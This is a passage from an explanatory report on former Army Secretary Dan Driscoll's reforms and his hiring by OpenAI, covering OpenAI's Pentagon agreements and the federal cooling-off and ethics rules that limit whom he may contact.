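| Commercial software first | Ordered, with a permanent regulation due by July 2028 | Driscoll's directive of 22 July 2026 |
| Open interfaces on equipment | Ordered, with guidance due by 22 November and a progress report by 22 December | Driscoll's directive of 24 August 2026 |

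The battalion is the clearest loss, although LaNeve gave that order while Driscoll was still in office. The renamed command is the best sign of continuity, but a new name is weak evidence of how much money or attention the work will get.

The two directives are probably the easiest of Driscoll's reforms to undo. He issued them on his own authority, so Telle or a permanent successor can revoke or rewrite them without asking Congress. They can also fail without being revoked, because the acquisition chief must write detailed rules for both and hundreds of programme managers must follow them. A manager who expects a new secretary within months has some reason to wait.

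The changes that Driscoll completed will be harder to reverse. The Army has ended the M10 Booker contract, merged the headquarters and closed seven air cavalry squadrons. To restore the squadrons, it would need crews and aircraft it has since sent elsewhere. Hegseth told Congress in May, according to Fox News, that Pentagon leaders were making sure the Army did not create "aviation capability gaps", but the squadrons had closed months earlier.

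## The move to OpenAI, November 2026

On 2 November 2026, two months after Driscoll's last full day as Army Secretary, OpenAI announced that he would join the company as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. US law allows a former Army Secretary to take such a job but limits whom he may contact on his new employer's behalf. The limits are much tighter for the Pentagon than for foreign governments.

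### The new post

The post is new at OpenAI. Driscoll will advise the company's senior leaders and outside partners on using advanced AI for national security and cyber defence, and will concentrate on work with American allies. He will also work with governments, companies and universities on what OpenAI calls "practical modernization initiatives", and help OpenAI staff understand what national security institutions need in their operations.

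That last duty may be the most useful to the company. Software engineers usually do not know why a tool that works in an office fails in an Army command post, but Driscoll had spent 18 months hearing soldiers explain why.

OpenAI wants the work to support "the buildout of democratic AI", a vague phrase that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, used for the spread of AI to other countries with the United States in the lead. In his statement, quoted in Meduza's *OpenAI hires Dan Driscoll, former US Army secretary* (2026), Altman also said that people "should have a say in how it's developed" and that Driscoll would help "strengthen American leadership".

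Driscoll said that national security requirements were "changing faster than at any time in the past fifty years" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI hires former US Army secretary for national security role* quotes him as saying that people who serve "deserve the very best tools we can put in their hands". His examples were fairly mundane: less paperwork, help making sense of information, and quicker answers. He did not mention weapons or targeting. These uses match what most Army staff used chatbots for while he was secretary, but they are little evidence of what OpenAI will eventually sell to armies.

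The company also said the hire builds on Daybreak, its programme for helping allies and partners withstand cyberattacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI has opened Daybreak to Ukraine and promoted it to American utilities. Driscoll already knows some Ukrainian officials.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that Reuters did not report Driscoll's start date, supervisor, pay or projects. It is also unclear whether he will work full time. None of the coverage mentions a promise by Driscoll to recuse himself from particular subjects, such as OpenAI's business with the Army.

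### OpenAI's work for the Pentagon

OpenAI had been building its defence business for about two years. In late 2024 it agreed to combine its models with drone-threat data from the defence company Anduril. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million for OpenAI to develop AI prototypes for combat and office work. This was small compared with the Army's software deals, such as the one with Palantir worth up to $10 billion.

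The bigger step was an agreement that allows the Pentagon to run OpenAI's models on its classified networks. Altman told staff at a meeting on the afternoon of Friday, 27 February 2026, that an agreement was emerging, and a few hours later he announced on X that it had been reached, according to Goldman (2026).

The agreement came at the end of a week of conflict between Hegseth and Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

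OpenAI nevertheless said that its own agreement had limits, which EconoTimes summarises. The Pentagon may not use the models for:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons
- high-stakes automated decisions

The first two limits are close to what Anthropic had asked for. Perhaps the wording differed in ways that mattered to the Pentagon, or perhaps Hegseth objected more to Anthropic than to the limits. The limits also still allow many uses. For example, a ban on "directing" autonomous weapons would not obviously stop an analyst from using a model to sort intelligence about possible targets, as long as a person made the decision.

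In July 2026 OpenAI published a separate set of principles for its work with governments. According to EconoTimes, the company wants this work to strengthen the rule of law, democratic accountability and "meaningful human judgment". The principles are broader than the February limits, since they apply to more than one agreement, but they are harder to test because people can disagree about how much human judgment is enough. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar requirement for human judgment.

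Nobody has reported that Driscoll had any part in the February agreement. OpenAI made it with Hegseth's department, and Driscoll spent much of that month on the Ukraine talks. EconoTimes notes that Reuters did not say whether his new job is limited to that agreement.

### Earlier hires from government

Driscoll is the latest of several national security and policy officials to join OpenAI. The best known is Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving those posts. OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

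OpenAI already had someone who knew the Army Secretary's office. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work in the company's government division, had been chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the Army Secretary under Biden. Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* lists more than 15 years of senior posts in defence, justice and intelligence. Driscoll's knowledge of the office is more recent, however, and he has ties to the current administration.

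In June 2026 the company also recruited Dean Ball, who had helped shape the administration's early AI policy at the White House. He said he would lead a new team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

### The rules for former officials

The main law is section 207 of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code). The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules for the executive branch, counts "seven substantive prohibitions" in it (OGE). Most of them bar a former official from contacting the government on an employer's behalf, but let him work for anyone. People call the time-limited ones cooling-off periods. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

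The table gives the rules most likely to affect Driscoll. The dates assume that he formally left office on 2 September 2026.

| Rule | What a former official may not do | How long | Does it reach Driscoll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207(a)(1) | Contact federal officials to influence a contract, or another matter with specific parties, that he personally worked on | For life | Yes |
| Section 207(a)(2) | Do the same for matters that were pending under his responsibility in his last year | Two years, to September 2028 | Yes |
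| Section 207(c) | Contact his old department to seek official action on any subject | One year, to September 2027 | Yes |
| Section 207(f) | Represent a foreign government before federal officials or members of Congress, or help it to influence officials | One year, to September 2027 | Yes |
| Procurement law, 41 U.S.C. 2104 | Take pay from a contractor after playing certain roles in its contracts worth over $10 million | One year from that role | Only if he played such a role for OpenAI |
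| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act | Lobby senior executive branch officials about Defense Department matters | Two years, to September 2028 | Almost certainly |

The permanent ban covers only a "particular matter" with specific parties, such as a contract, a lawsuit or an investigation, that the former official worked on "personally and substantially". The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* applies the ban to any communication or appearance the former official makes "with the intent to influence". General policies have no specific parties, so the permanent ban would not cover Driscoll's directive on commercial software.

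The two-year ban in section 207 covers any matter that was pending under his responsibility in his last year and that he knew or should have known about, even if he never worked on it. An Army Secretary is responsible for an enormous number of contracts, so this ban covers far more of them than the permanent one.

The one-year ban in section 207(c) applies to senior officials regardless of what they worked on. They include officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political appointees. The Army Secretary is on its second level. Officials on the first level, such as the Defense Secretary, face a two-year version that also covers contacts with top appointees in other departments.

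Congress later passed Section 1045 because it thought the existing limits on lobbying by senior military figures were too weak. It bars three- and four-star officers, and civilians of equivalent grade, from lobbying on Pentagon business for two years. One- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents get a one-year ban. The law does not mention the Army Secretary by title, but it would be odd to apply the ban to four-star generals and exempt the civilian they reported to.

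### May he call the Army?

Until September 2027, section 207(c) would make it illegal for Driscoll to call the general in charge of Army recruiting and suggest, for example, that recruiters try an OpenAI model, because he would be asking his old department for official action on OpenAI's behalf. The ban would apply even if the idea was new and he had never dealt with OpenAI as secretary.

The contact bans in section 207 cover communications and appearances, so Driscoll may still tell colleagues how the Army buys software, suggest whom they should approach and help them write a proposal. His colleagues could then present it, as long as he did not intend the Army to know that the message came from him.

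Section 1045, however, uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying, which includes research and planning to support someone else's lobbying contact. If Driscoll prepared a colleague to lobby a general, his preparation could count as lobbying. The restriction applies only to contacts with certain officials, roughly generals, admirals, political appointees and White House staff, so helping a colleague pitch to a colonel would be safer.

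From September 2027 he could call a colonel or a civilian contracting officer himself about a new project, but he could not lobby a general or a political appointee until a year later.

Driscoll would still face restrictions on older contracts. If Anduril wanted to add OpenAI's models to its large Army contract of March 2026, he could not press any federal official to change that contract before September 2028. If he had been personally involved in the award, he could never do so. The bans apply even though his new employer did not win the contract.

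### May he call the wider Pentagon?

For the first year, Driscoll's ban covers the whole Defense Department, including Hegseth's office. The Office of Government Ethics treats the Army, Navy and Air Force as separate from the rest of the department for some former officials, so a former senior Army civil servant might be free to contact the Navy. Section 207 denies this exemption to people on the Executive Schedule, such as Driscoll.

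Section 207(c) covers any department where an official served during his last year in government. That probably includes the Justice Department, because Driscoll was acting director of its Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives until April 2026.

The longer bans in section 207 restrict Driscoll less at the Pentagon than at the Army. OpenAI's main agreements, from June 2025 and February 2026, were with parts of the Pentagon that did not answer to the Army Secretary. Unless Driscoll worked on those agreements himself, section 207 would let him discuss them with Pentagon officials from September 2027. Section 1045 would still stop him from lobbying the department's generals and political appointees about them until September 2028.

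Section 1045 also bars Driscoll from lobbying his friend Vice President Vance or White House staff about the Defense Department, so he could not ask Vance to help OpenAI win a Pentagon contract. These rules do not stop him from raising an unrelated matter, such as the electricity supply for data centres. He may also lobby Congress for OpenAI straight away, because the bans on contacting officials for a private employer do not cover Congress.

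### May he call an allied ministry?

Driscoll may generally contact foreign governments on OpenAI's behalf, because the contact bans are meant to protect the US government from its own former officials. If OpenAI wants to sell a model to Poland's defence ministry, for example, he may call the ministry for the company now.

That could help explain why OpenAI focused his job on allies, where he can be useful to the company soonest. OpenAI has not said so, and his work as secretary could also explain the focus, since he had negotiated in Europe and announced a drone marketplace for allied countries.

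He has to be more careful when the ally wants something from Washington. Suppose the Polish ministry likes OpenAI's model but needs the Pentagon's permission to connect it to an American system. Until September 2027, section 207(f) bars Driscoll from putting Poland's case to American officials or members of Congress, and from privately advising the ministry on how to persuade officials. This is stricter than the rule for his work for OpenAI, which he may help behind the scenes. He can explain to the ministry how the model works, but he should leave the conversation when it turns to persuading Washington.

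Section 207(b) may also restrict the advice Driscoll can give about the Ukraine peace talks. For a year after leaving office, former officials who took part in trade or treaty negotiations in their last year of service may not use certain non-public information to advise others about those negotiations. Driscoll's last known round of peace talks was in February 2026, well within his last year in office. However, the law defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, and it is not clear that a Ukraine deal would be one. Helping Ukraine defend its networks through Daybreak would in any case be a different subject from the peace talks. His duty to protect classified information has no end date.

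### Could OpenAI pay him?

The procurement law is the only rule here that can stop a former official from accepting a salary. It bars people who were directly involved in a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for one year. It applies to people such as the contracting officer, the programme manager, or whoever personally decided to award the contract. It also covers prototype agreements, even though most normal procurement rules do not.

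An Army Secretary does not automatically fall into any of these categories. He ranks far above the people who choose suppliers, and the ban would apply to him only if he had personally made one of the decisions the law lists. There is no public evidence that Driscoll did this for OpenAI, and the Army did not award the company's $200 million agreement.

The same body of law does bar Driscoll, as a former official, from disclosing a competitor's bid or the government's assessment of the bids before the Army or another agency has awarded the contract. He therefore could not tell his colleagues at OpenAI what a rival had offered to charge, but he can use his general experience to explain what national security institutions need, which is partly why OpenAI hired him.

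Driscoll may also have received an ethics letter. Under a 2008 law, top Pentagon officials who personally took part in a purchase of more than $10 million must ask for a written opinion on these restrictions before accepting pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving office. The rule quite possibly applies to Driscoll, given how closely he followed some of the Army's purchases. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the letters, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have released one.

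### Talking about a job while in office

Section 208 of Title 18 bars a serving official who has begun negotiating for a job from taking part in a particular matter that would affect the prospective employer's finances. It does not forbid the negotiations themselves. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires senior officials to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting such negotiations.

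An Army Secretary is fully subject to both laws. If Driscoll had discussed a job with OpenAI while in office, he could have complied by filing the notice and handing any decision about the company to somebody else.

Nothing public suggests that such talks took place. OpenAI did not say who made the first approach or when, and two months is long enough to arrange a job from scratch. The press was reporting by 21 August that he would probably leave, so OpenAI and other employers had even longer to consider hiring him.

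The date of the first conversation would matter mainly because of the software directive Driscoll signed in July, which favours commercial products. Even if the conversation came before he signed it, section 208 might not apply, because a policy on all commercial software may be too general to count as a particular matter.

### The conflict-of-interest debate

The day after the announcement, Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Fortune that the job could raise some conflict-of-interest concerns. Rogelberg reports that Lee described the hire as part of a "trend" at OpenAI of recruiting significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

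Judging by Nakasone, Mulligan and Ball, the trend is real. Whether it amounts to a conflict of interest depends on what each person does. A company that sells to governments has an ordinary reason to employ people who understand them, and a government benefits if its AI suppliers know what soldiers need.

The cooling-off rules barely address a harder problem, which is that an official who expects to work in an industry may favor it while in office without ever talking to a particular company. As secretary, Driscoll made commercial software the Army's first choice, and OpenAI sells commercial software. But his own convictions explain the policy well enough. At his confirmation hearing, before he had any power to help the industry, he complained about the Army's slow access to AI. Hegseth was also pushing the whole Pentagon in the same direction.

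At the same hearing, Driscoll had agreed with Senator Elizabeth Warren that the revolving door between the Pentagon and its contractors was a problem. It is unclear how much he dealt with OpenAI as secretary. In 2025 the Army commissioned four people into Detachment 201, including OpenAI executive Kevin Weil, but this does not show whether Driscoll made any decisions about the company.

Nakasone's appointment drew sharper criticism. Responsible Statecraft agreed that AI safety was extremely important but argued that OpenAI should not use it to "ram through" his appointment. Nakasone joined the board and its safety and security committee, which gave him a formal role in overseeing the company. Driscoll's post is advisory, so he has less control over what OpenAI does, but it may bring him closer to its customers.

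Neither OpenAI nor Driscoll appears to have answered the conflict-of-interest concern directly. The closest either has come is Driscoll's statement that he joined to help the United States and its allies use AI "responsibly", which is about the technology, not his contacts. OpenAI could answer much of the concern by publishing his ethics letter, if he has one, and saying whether he will stay out of its Army business. As of 5 December 2026, no member of Congress or watchdog group seems to have publicly objected to the hire.
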